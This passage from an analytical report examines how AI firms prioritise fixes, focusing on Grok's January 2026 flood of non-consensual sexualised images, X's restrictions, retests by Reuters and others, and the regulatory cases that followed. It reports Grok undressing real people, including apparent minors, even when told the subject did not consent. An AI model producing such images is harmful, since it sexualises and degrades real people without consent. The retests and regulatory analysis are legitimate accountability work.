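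### Did suicide come first because it is the gravest harm?

Severity explains much of the improvement in how chatbots handle suicide. Death is irreversible, and someone who says they intend to die may be in danger within minutes. OpenAI was training its models to handle self-harm in early 2023, more than a year before Garcia filed suit. According to the Common Sense Media assessment, Anthropic's chatbot had also improved at handling suicide, although no wrongful-death suit against Anthropic was known at the time.

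OpenAI also seems to have chosen what to work on next by severity. It said it turned to psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense and serious symptoms. It did not address depression separately because, it said, its work on suicide already covered the most acute form. The clinicians it consulted agreed with these priorities.

Eating disorders are the hardest case for this explanation. Anorexia has one of the highest death rates of any mental illness, yet eating disorders were not among OpenAI's three areas. OpenAI's stricter settings for teenagers limit content that promotes extreme dieting, but that is different from noticing that a user is ill. Because anorexia usually kills slowly, a company might reply that it ranked harms by urgency as well as severity. But that slowness also makes it difficult to prove in court that a chatbot caused a death, so urgency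 and legal exposure would again lead to the same priorities.

Difficulty of detection is at least as good an explanation for the harms that remained. A sentence about wanting to die is much easier to recognise than an eating disorder that emerges over 30 messages about stomach pain. Because the four chatbots shared failures, Common Sense Media concluded that the problem lies in the technology itself. But in its tests, Claude was better than the others at connecting scattered symptoms and harder to distract from them, even without any settings for teenagers, so the other companies could probably have done more with the technology of late 2025.

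## Grok's sexualised images: what X and xAI changed and what retests found

In late December 2025, many people on the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Grok's maker, xAI, also owned X, so one company controlled both the chatbot and the platform where the images appeared. In January the company announced several restrictions, which researchers and journalists tested within days. A request to undress someone is fairly easy to recognise, so "it was hard to detect" is a weaker excuse here than it was for the mental health harms.

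The main harm is sexualised images of real people who did not consent. Some of the images show children and may be child sexual abuse material, while the legality of the images of adults varies by country. Related harms include violent and racist edits of real people's photos, and Nazi and terrorist propaganda.

### How many images there were

X users can ask Grok's public account to alter an image. Grok also has its own app and website, with an image and video generator called Grok Imagine. In August 2025, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" to the website that allowed adult content, including full nudity, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit that investigates online platforms.

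Requests on X for Grok to undress people grew during December and surged after the 31st, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

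Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised:

| Source | Images examined | Period | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed someone in minimal attire |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, chosen at random | 29 December to 8 January | 65% sexualised |
| New York Times | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |

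Bouchaud (2026) ran the AI Forensics study, *Grok Unleashed*. He collected the images without filtering them by subject and used a Google model to describe each one. He then checked 100 by hand and got the same proportions. Of the images showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, 81% showed women. About 2% of all the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud looked through these himself and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, a few of them very young children.

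The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, used AI-assisted analysis on a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made during the study period. It classed 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and 101 of those appeared to show children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, this gives an estimate of about 3 million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 that appeared to show children.

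The figure for children is much less certain than the total because it is based on only 101 images of children found in the sample. Chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud found 30 in a sample of the same size, which would imply only about 7,000, although most of his sample predated the surge and he used a different definition.

None of these figures directly measures consent. The Center counted swimwear as sexualised and did not examine the original photos or the users' requests, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Bouchaud has some indirect evidence from a separate set of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok. Of these, 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. But only about a quarter of the 50,000 posts asked for an image.

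The lowest estimate is the New York Times' 1.8 million images of women. Conger and colleagues compare it with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual content, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

The most clearly illegal images seem to have come from Grok's standalone app rather than the chatbot on X. On 8 January, the Internet Watch Foundation said it had found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 on the dark web, allegedly made with Grok. It had found nothing as clearly illegal from the chatbot on X, according to Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026). The news site Indicator attributes the criminal images to the app.

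### What the companies changed

The first responses concerned minors and illegal content. In late December, Grok's account posted an apology for sexualised images of two girls aged between 12 and 16. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that a few days later the account said it had found "lapses in safeguards" and was urgently fixing them. The account generates its replies automatically, so neither post is good evidence of what the company had decided.

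On 3 January, Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. According to TechSpot, an X spokesperson told reporters that the company removed illegal content, suspended the accounts responsible and worked with the police where necessary. PTI's *X implements tech measures to prevent Grok from generating sexualised AI content* (2026) reported that X removed about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts after a complaint from the Indian government. The companies punished users and removed images afterwards, but these measures did not change what Grok could produce. The measures also fit the claim that legal exposure shapes what gets fixed well, because the companies decided what to act on by whether it was illegal.

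On 9 January, X limited image generation and editing by Grok's account to paying subscribers. Fortune (2026) explained that a user with a credit card on file is, in theory, easier to identify after misuse. Paying subscribers had made only 22% of the images in AI Forensics' data, so the limit excluded the users behind most of them. It was in one sense the broadest of the fixes, because it applied to every kind of image and victim. But anyone who paid could still use the capability, and AI Forensics accused X of making money from the restriction. Quartz found that people who did not pay could still edit images on X.

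*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes two further measures that X announced on 14 January. The first stopped Grok's account from editing photos of real people to show them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for paying users. The second, a geoblock (a restriction based on the user's location), stopped users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

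X's descriptions of the geoblock varied. Its statement mentioned only Grok's account and the version of Grok inside X. Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash*, which drew on an interview with X's managing director in Britain, reported that the geoblock would also cover the separate app and would apply in Britain if a planned law took effect.

| Measure | Users restricted | Products | Countries | Images |
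| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalties, 3 January | Anyone who made illegal content | Grok | All, under local law | Illegal content |
| Subscriber limit, 9 January | Non-paying users | Grok's account on X | All | Every kind |
| Editing block, 14 January | Everyone | Grok's account on X | All | Real people in revealing clothing |
| Geoblock, 14 January | Everyone | Grok on X, and reportedly the app | Only where such images are illegal | Real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes |

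The editing block is the best evidence against the claim that X and xAI were concerned only with child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It protected adults as well as children, and it applied even where a picture of an adult in a bikini was lawful.

On 24 March, a British MP suggested to Wifredo Fernández, a government affairs director at X, that Grok could still undress women outside the UK. Fernández replied that X had disabled this, and confirmed that he meant worldwide, according to the transcript of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry* (2026).

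The committee also asked for details of Grok's protections against violence towards women and girls. Fernández (2026) wrote in *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing* that xAI trains its models to decline harmful requests, gives them standing instructions to refuse, and filters requests and outputs in "certain risk categories". He did not say whether those categories include undressing people, and did not mention the January block.

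### Retests of Grok's account on X

AI Forensics repeated its measurement on 13 and 14 January. The share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%.

The drop is large, but it does not isolate the effect of the editing block. AI Forensics counted images that users requested, and X had by then excluded users who did not pay, so part of the drop could reflect a change in who was asking or what they asked for. The measurement also came on or before the day of X's announcement. X may have switched on the block early, but unannounced changes could also have caused the drop.

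Other evidence suggests the block worked on the public account. Conger and colleagues found that in the week after the announcement, Grok's account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, but still produced pictures of them in some other revealing clothes. The Centre for Information Resilience, a group that investigates online abuse, concluded in *Grok'd* that even basic safeguards can be effective against such abuse.

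X was slower to remove the images that Grok had already posted. Holyrood reported that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still online on 15 January, almost two weeks after X promised to remove illegal content. Not all 101 were necessarily illegal, but they were the images that exposed X to the most legal risk.

### Retests of the chatbot, app and website

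The January measures did much less outside the public account. By 20 January, AI Forensics had examined 2,000 conversations with Grok, and the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. They included fake images of politicians and of people who appeared to be minors, which the researchers reported to French regulators. Grok could still produce material far more explicit than the bikini pictures on X, although the sample does not show how common such images were among everything people made with Grok.

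WIRED's reporters tried the website with free accounts in Britain and the United States. *Elon Musk's Grok 'Undressing' Problem Isn't Fixed* reports that Grok removed the clothing from two images of men without any apparent restriction. Bouchaud told WIRED that he had also succeeded with an image of someone who appeared to be a woman.

A reporter for The Verge, an American technology site, tested Grok on photos of himself, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026). Grok undressed him for free on the app, on the website and through the chatbot interface on X, and the website did not require an account. Grok also put him in sexual poses and added genitals he had not asked for. It sometimes blurred an image but rarely refused.

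The most systematic retest came from the news agency Reuters, and Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) appeared on 3 February. Six men and three women in Britain and the United States gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They used invented scenarios in which the person in the photo had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the full results:

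- Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts, or 82%. In 31 of the 45, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person.
- On 27 and 28 January, it did so in 29 of 43 attempts, or 67%.

Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate in the second round reflected a change to Grok or chance. With so few attempts, the drop of 14 percentage points has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, so chance could explain it. There was also no comparable test from before the fix. The first round began the day X announced the block, so some attempts may have come before it took full effect, but that cannot explain the failures two weeks later.

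The reporters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, which American law treats more severely, and Grok did not produce any. The 82% and 67% figures therefore cover images with less legal exposure, and do not show how Grok would have handled the requests most likely to break the law.

X and xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. xAI repeatedly sent the same automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies."

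### The June report and later replies

Explicit images of real women were still on Grok's own service in June. WIRED examined images and videos that users had made public through Grok Imagine and found celebrities and at least one politician among the subjects (*Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women*, 2026). Some images showed full nudity or sex acts, and others showed women held against their will. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, reports that there were dozens of items, only some of them photorealistic.

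WIRED's count has no total to compare it with, so it cannot show whether such images had become rarer since January. It does cast doubt on Fernández's March assurance, at least if that covered Grok's own app and website. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that xAI removed the material at the links WIRED had found. LAION likewise removed the exact photos that Human Rights Watch had listed.

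According to *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026), in July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. The suit follows Musk's position in January that the user is responsible, although the suit concerns adults as well as children.

In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over sexual images of women and girls. X responded with a long statement about protecting children. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes its tone as far more serious than in January. No retest with a known number of attempts has come to light since Reuters' second round in January.

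### Four gaps in the fix

The clearest gap is that the editing block applied to Grok's account on X but not to the Grok app or website, as Conger and colleagues confirmed. WIRED and AI Forensics had reported on 7 January, before the fix, that the website could produce fully explicit images. It is unknown whether users blocked on X then went to the app or website to make such images, because nobody outside the company can count images that people make in private.

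*Sexualized images on X*, which Marsh wrote for the research group AlgorithmWatch, reports that X also has many AI-generated sexual images unrelated to Grok and that the company blocked the group's research into them.

The geoblock was meant to apply only in places that prohibit such images, but the retests found little difference between countries. WIRED got the same result on the website in Britain and the United States, even though the British government was bringing its new law into force that week. On the British app, Grok did ask a reporter for a year of birth before undressing a man in a photo. That age check protects young users from seeing sexual images, but it doesn't protect the person in the photo. If X did disable the function worldwide by March, the gap in the geoblock's coverage has closed on X, but nobody is known to have tested this by making the same requests from several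 countries.

There is little evidence that Grok protected women better than men. The Verge's result suggests it did, but no known test has compared men and women using the same requests on the same product. X's announcement referred to "real people", which includes men, and Bouchaud's test on the website also worked on an apparent woman. Reuters used photos of both sexes but did not publish separate results for each. The Verge's reporter did get Grok to undress him through the chatbot on X, so the failure was not confined to the website.

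The January block concerned revealing clothes, but Grok had also produced many other harmful images. Bouchaud found Nazi symbols and ISIS propaganda, including images of executions, and noted that France and Germany strictly regulate the distribution of such content. Indicator described edits that showed women in scenes suggesting physical assault. AI Forensics points out that removing a Muslim woman's hijab in a photo can also be abusive, but laws on "sexually explicit" images do not cover it.

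X's general rules already banned some of this, including hateful abuse and violent threats, but X did not announce any new technical block on it in January. Of the gaps, this one most resembles "headline only", although X could have fixed it without announcing it, and no known retest has measured it since.

### A narrow fix or a weak one?

Reuters' results fit poorly with the claim that legal exposure shapes what gets fixed, because the chatbot still produced sexualised images in most attempts two weeks after the announcement. The suspected images of minors on Grok's own service fit even less well, since they carried the greatest legal exposure. In both cases the fix was weak, whatever it was meant to cover.

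Reuters put the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time, so the difficulty of detecting such requests does not excuse Grok's weakness. Campaign Asia notes that earlier reports had found ChatGPT and Gemini capable of similar edits. By January, however, the rivals had working safeguards. xAI evidently had some too, since Grok's account on X was ignoring requests that the website still fulfilled.

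Illegality alone can't easily explain why the companies restricted Grok's public account on X first, because the clearly illegal images reported by the Internet Watch Foundation allegedly came from Grok's app. Publicity explains this better, since anyone could see the images on X, while the app's users could keep theirs private. The likelihood of enforcement explains it too. AI Forensics notes that the EU's main law on online platforms covers X but not Grok's own app and website, and warned that pressure on X would leave the same capabilities available elsewhere.

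The geoblock was explicitly limited to countries where the images were illegal. Publicity cannot explain that limit, because the outrage was international and a company that wanted only to calm it would have gained little by restricting the images in some countries but not others. The geoblock is the most direct evidence in this case that legal exposure shapes what gets fixed, though it is only one of the measures and X now says it has disabled the function everywhere.

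Commercial interest probably also limited the fix. xAI had deliberately offered adult content since August 2025, well before the incident. X's head of product boasted of record engagement in early January, although he did not mention the images. Oregon and Virginia allege that the company gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users, but no court has ruled on this yet. A policy of allowing adult content would explain why Grok Imagine still permitted nudity, but not why the software accepted photos of real people whom the user had described as unwilling, when X claimed "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity.

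## Grok and the regulators: how statutes set the limits of the investigations

In early 2026, regulators in several countries opened cases over Grok's sexualised images. Each could enforce only its own statutes, which apply to particular kinds of content and service, so each case left out something the incident had exposed. Ofcom's investigation of X is the best example, because the British communications regulator has published what it investigated, what it had no power to investigate and what it later set aside.

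### The duties Ofcom set out to examine

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act 2023 a week later. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), cites widespread reports that people were using Grok on X to create and share material that might be intimate image abuse, child sexual abuse material or pornography that children could see.

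The Act places two main sets of duties on a platform like X. Under the illegal content duties, the company must assess the risk that people will encounter illegal material, take proportionate steps to prevent this, and remove the material swiftly once it knows it is there. Under the children's duties, it must assess and reduce the risks to children from content that is mostly lawful for adults, such as pornography. These duties protect only children who might see harmful content, so CSAM comes under the illegal content duties even though it depicts children.

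When X announced its restrictions on Grok in mid-January, Ofcom (2026) called them "a welcome development" but kept the investigation open. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, Ofcom announced an audit in February in which its researchers would test X and Grok using accounts and devices managed by Ofcom. The audit could be the best retest of Grok on X, but no results are publicly known.

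### Why the Grok app was out of reach

On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained why it was investigating X but not xAI. The Online Safety Act regulates services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. It applies to Grok's account on X because other users can see the images posted there. In the standalone app, a user can make an image that no other user sees. If the chatbot makes the image without searching the internet, the Act generally applies only if users can share it with other users of the chatbot or if it is pornographic. For pornography, the Act requires an age check.

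Ofcom therefore concluded that it was "currently unable to investigate" the standalone service's creation of illegal images, including any made by undressing a child in a photo. The law did let Ofcom examine whether children could get into the app. It was still considering a case against xAI over age checks, but is not known to have opened one.

This is a serious gap, because the clearly illegal images of girls that the Internet Watch Foundation reported in January allegedly came from the app. Anyone who made them committed a crime, but Ofcom had no power over the company for supplying the tool. However, the Act might apply to the images that WIRED found in June, because users had made them public on Grok's own service.

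Even on X, the investigation concerns how the images spread, not how users created them. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis from January, notes that the offence of creating such images was not yet in force. According to Ofcom, creating or requesting an intimate image without consent became illegal on 6 February, more than three weeks after the investigation began.

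### What Ofcom set aside in October

On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. This is how the sections of the Act that it had originally listed now stand:

| Duty | Section of the Act | Status after 14 October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assess the risks of illegal content | 9 | Under investigation |
| Protect users from illegal content | 10 | Under investigation |
| Assess the risks to children | 11 | Set aside |
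| Protect children from harmful content | 12 | Set aside |
| Let users report content | 20 | Set aside for content harmful to children, under 20(4) |
| Handle complaints | 21 | Set aside for content harmful to children, under 21(5) |
| Respect free expression and privacy | 22 | Under investigation |

While gathering evidence, Ofcom found that accounts X had not verified as belonging to adults could, in certain circumstances, still view pornography behind an age gate. It raised this with X, which immediately fixed the gate so that it worked consistently. Ofcom then narrowed the case to concentrate on illegal content, which it said would let it proceed "in a timely and efficient way".

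The fault had little to do with Grok. It appeared only under specific conditions, and Ofcom said it was not directly related to the reports that had prompted the investigation. Ofcom had found a different harm to different people, and X fixed it without a fine or a court order. That counts against the idea that companies repair only the harm that makes headlines. But X was under investigation for breaching that same duty, so the fix is weak evidence of what a company does without legal pressure.

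A regulator can prompt a fix for an adjacent harm and then stop examining the duty concerned. After X corrected its age gates, Ofcom stopped examining whether X had properly assessed the risks to children in the first place, a duty much wider than the fault in the gates. Ofcom made no findings on the duties it set aside, so there is no public account of how long the gates had failed or how many children got past them. X faces no penalty over this unless Ofcom returns to the subject, which Ofcom says it may do if more information comes to light.

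The duties to protect children were also the main part of the case that could cover lawful content. Besides pornography, they cover content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, as well as bullying, racist abuse and realistic violence. Ofcom opened this part of the case because of pornography and may never have looked at the other kinds of content. But since October, a racist or violent edit of someone's photo has been relevant to the investigation only if it is illegal.

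Ofcom is still pursuing the children's duties in other cases. In September, Ofcom (2026) opened a case on whether Pornhub's provider keeps children away from pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta's compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026), which began eight days before the narrowing, also covers Meta's assessment of risks to children. So the decision looks specific to X. Ofcom's focus in the Grok case may have shifted before October, because Ofcom already described the case as one about illegal content in a statement that DIGIT quoted in May.

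Ofcom dealt separately with hate and terrorist material, another adjacent harm. In May it accepted commitments from X on how it would handle British users' reports of suspected illegal hate and terror content. Ofcom (2026) cited evidence from anti-racism and other expert groups, and recent attacks on British Jews. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, X was reviewing such reports faster by October, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X removed illegal content. The commitments might cover some of the propaganda Grok produced, but only if it is illegal and someone on X reports it.

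### One degrading image under several laws

Suppose someone gives a chatbot a photo of a woman in office clothes and asks it to show her kneeling in a bikini with a dog collar around her neck. The image looks real, she is identifiable, and she did not agree to it. It is degrading, but she is not nude.

CSAM law does not apply because she is an adult, but it might if she were 17. The American statute covers the "lascivious exhibition" of a minor's genitals or pubic area, and in 1994 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Knox* that this could include images of clothed children. In Britain, Ofcom notes, it is illegal to possess "intimate" images of anyone under 18, including artificial ones. The same edit could therefore be a serious crime if she were 17 but lawful in some places once she turned 18.

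The main American law on intimate images of adults is the Take It Down Act of 2025. Under the Act, it is a crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent if this causes harm or the publisher intends it to. The Act also covers AI-generated images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. But an image is intimate under the Act only if it shows "uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus, or post-pubescent female nipple", sexual fluids on or from someone's body, or sexually explicit conduct. The bikini picture shows none of these, so the woman could not use the Act to make X remove it. The Act also does not cover images that someone makes and keeps private, however explicit they are.

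British law covers more. Under the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, as amended, it is a crime to share an image that "shows, or appears to show" a person in an intimate state without their consent. The Act counts body parts as exposed even if they are "covered only with underwear". A bikini is a harder case. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, summarises the definition as also including parts obscured to about the extent that underwear would cover them. The definition also includes people doing something that a reasonable person would consider sexual, so a court might decide that the collar and the pose were enough. It does not include pictures that humiliate someone in a non-sexual way, for example by adding bruises. The Act does mention humiliation, but as a motive for sharing an image that is already intimate.

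The EU ban covers realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or the person engaged in "sexually explicit activities", according to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. It expressly excludes "partially nude depictions where intimate parts are not revealed", unless they show sexually explicit activity. The ban therefore probably allows the picture with the collar. It apparently also allows the typical image that Grok posted on X in January, a woman in a bikini.

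The European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs who negotiated the text, as saying that nudification apps have "the purpose of humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people. The ban he helped secure, however, depends on exposure and sexual activity, not on degradation.

Small changes to the example change the answers. No court is known to have ruled on pictures like these, so the table gives the most natural reading of each text.

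| The woman appears | Take It Down Act | British offences | EU ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In a bikini | Not covered | Arguable | Not covered |
| In underwear | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Clothed, with semen on her face | Covered | Perhaps, under a new offence | Unclear |
| Topless | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The new British offence is in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which lists "semen-defaced images" separately from intimate photographs. The offence had not come into force by July 2026. Lawmakers tend to add degrading images to the law one type at a time, so each addition still leaves other types out.

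These definitions can determine how a product behaves. X's January geoblock, for example, applied only where images of real people in bikinis or underwear were illegal. The Take It Down Act and the EU ban generally would not trigger it, but the British offences would trigger it for images of people in underwear and possibly for those in bikinis.

### The EU ban on nudification tools

The EU ban covers fewer images than the British offences, but it applies directly to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market. It therefore covers the Grok app and website, which Ofcom could not investigate for creating illegal images. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Before then, according to Euronews (2026), no single EU law specifically prohibited nudification. For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million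 or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A company breaks the rule if its system is intended to make the prohibited material, or if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system has no reasonable and adequate safeguards against it. Jarovsky also quotes a narrower test for users, who break the rule only if they use the system for the purpose of making such material.

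Retests could therefore become legal evidence. Repeated attempts like those Reuters made in January are a good way to show that an outcome is reproducible. Many of the images Reuters got might fall outside the ban, though, because its reporters had not asked for full nudity. The European Union also left room for CSAM retests by stating in the preamble that the ban should not prevent legitimate testing of whether a system complies, where national law provides a defence. American researchers have no such protection under federal law, so the first solid outside retests for CSAM may come from Europe.

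It is too early to judge the ban's effect. The day after it began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026). In June, one national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not yet fully defined how national authorities and the European AI Office would divide enforcement.

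### The European Commission's case

The European Commission had opened its own case against X on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the case concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service in the EU. At the same time, the Commission extended an older investigation into the software that recommends posts to X's users.

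The Commission's case has a wider legal basis than Ofcom's. It rests on Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). Those articles require very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These risks include illegal content, but also harm to fundamental rights, gender-based violence, and harm to minors or to people's mental wellbeing. The Commission's concerns include content linked to gender-based violence, according to *EU Opens Probe into Grok Image Manipulation and X's Recommender System* (Truță, 2026). The picture with the collar could therefore count against X even if making it was legal.

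In practice, this breadth depends on what the company puts in its own risk assessment. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a forthcoming study which found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the DSA mentioned or assessed Grok. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission accepts this, platforms will find it harder to leave an integrated chatbot out of their assessments.

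Vergnolle also found that X interpreted "protection of minors" narrowly. Its reports focused mostly on age checks and minors' access to the platform, and so treated children mainly as users. But the Grok incident also harmed children who may never have used X, by sexualising their photos. In one report, X described CSAM as a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies concentrate on the harm with the greatest legal exposure, because CSAM is among the most clearly illegal content a platform can host. X may have trusted controls designed for images that users upload, and given less thought to images that Grok generates.

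Vergnolle calls the case a test of whether the DSA works. If the Commission cannot enforce it against CSAM, where illegality is "least in doubt", she sees little hope of enforcing it against more contested harms such as disinformation and addictive design. Her argument is sound for CSAM in general, but she counts all of the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimated 23,000 images of children as CSAM, and the estimate does not show that they all are. The Commission is not known to have reached a decision in the ten months since it opened the case.

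### Data protection

Data protection law covers more images than any of the intimate-image laws, because a recognisable photo of someone is personal data whether or not it shows nudity.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), announced an investigation of both X and xAI on 3 February, the same day that Ofcom explained why it could not pursue xAI over the creation of images. According to Ofcom's summary, the ICO is looking at how Grok was developed as well as how it was deployed. It will consider whether the companies processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. It can therefore examine the app, the training of the model and the picture with the collar. No outcome is known, so the investigation so far shows only what the law allows the ICO to examine.

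### Minnesota's law and a fix for one state

Minnesota's ban on nudification, which took effect on 1 August 2026, filled part of the gap left by the Take It Down Act. It bars website operators and software developers from letting users generate realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photo, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Because it regulates the tool as well as publication, it also applies to images that people make in private. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages.

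xAI changed Grok in response to Minnesota's law on AI nudification. eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* reports that xAI said it had disabled nudification for users in the state, and that its moderation of image-editing prompts from there had risen by more than 10%. xAI's rules already prohibited users everywhere from nudifying real people, but it introduced these restrictions specifically for Minnesota.

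The Minnesota change is the strongest evidence from the Grok case that legal exposure shapes what gets fixed. Publicity can't explain a change confined to one state, and neither can severity or ease of detection, because the images and the software were the same elsewhere. The change also adds to the doubts about X's assurance in March that it had disabled undressing worldwide, unless that assurance covered only Grok on X.

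xAI had sued to block the law on 27 July. Fortune (2026) reports three of its objections:

- The law has no exemption for companies that try in good faith to prevent such images.
- It covers images that the person shown agreed to, or even made.
- Its definition of an "intimate part" includes body parts that people routinely show in public.

If xAI is right about the definition, the law might even cover the bikini picture. In September, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, partly because xAI had waited so long to sue, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). But on 2 October, a federal appeals court blocked it while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). xAI has since been free to lift the restrictions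 in Minnesota. A simple retest would show whether it did, but nobody is known to have done one.

Other states have relied on existing law. The November suits by Oregon and Virginia concern how the company designed Grok as well as whether each image was illegal.

### The case for a narrow focus

One good reason for regulators to keep an investigation narrow is that their legal authority is limited. Ofcom can act only on harms that the Online Safety Act covers, and it said that any change to its powers was a matter for the government and Parliament. This fully explains why it took no action on the app in February, but not its October decision, because Ofcom had the power to continue investigating the children's duties and chose not to.

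The need for proof is a better reason for that decision. Ofcom needs evidence on each duty, and it must issue a provisional decision and consider X's response before it can rule against the company. Every extra duty gives X another point to contest. Ofcom says a fair process helps to ensure that its decisions "stick". That matters more when the company is American. Simmons & Simmons note that a separate case in the US courts is already challenging Ofcom's enforcement against American companies.

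The argument about speed is harder to assess. Ofcom is not known to have issued even a provisional decision nearly 11 months after opening the investigation, though it has promised another update before the end of 2026. A broader case might have taken longer, but X had already fixed the age gates, so the remaining work on the children's duties may have been fairly small.

Lawmakers also have to consider free expression. The preamble to the EU ban describes it as "closely tailored" because it covers only realistic images of identifiable people, allows images made with consent, and requires only reasonable safeguards from companies whose systems are not intended for nudification. These limits address most of xAI's objections to the Minnesota law. The appeals court gave no reasons for blocking that law, so its breadth may not have been the problem, but while suspended it protects fewer people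 than a narrower law in force would.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok altogether, according to Simmons & Simmons, which stopped all lawful uses along with the harmful ones. Ofcom could ask a court to order broadband providers to block X, but it says the law sets a high bar for such orders and that it is unlikely to seek them routinely, given their effect on freedom of expression.

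## How far a US court or the FTC may go beyond the proven violation

Ofcom chose to narrow its case against X, but in the United States the law often limits how broad a remedy can be. A federal court can generally order only what repairs the injury the plaintiff proved. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also forbid conduct beyond what it found unlawful, which lawyers call *fencing-in relief*. A fix that follows a court order may therefore be narrow because of the limits on the court's power rather than the company's priorities.

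### Why a court's order follows the injury

In the leading case, 22 prisoners sued in 1990 on behalf of every prisoner in Arizona's state system, arguing that poor legal facilities kept them from bringing cases to court. After a three-month trial, a judge agreed and issued a 25-page order for the whole system. It set prison library hours, gave each prisoner ten hours a week there and specified the qualifications librarians needed. It also required extra help for prisoners who could not read or did not speak English, and library visits for those segregated for disciplinary or security reasons.

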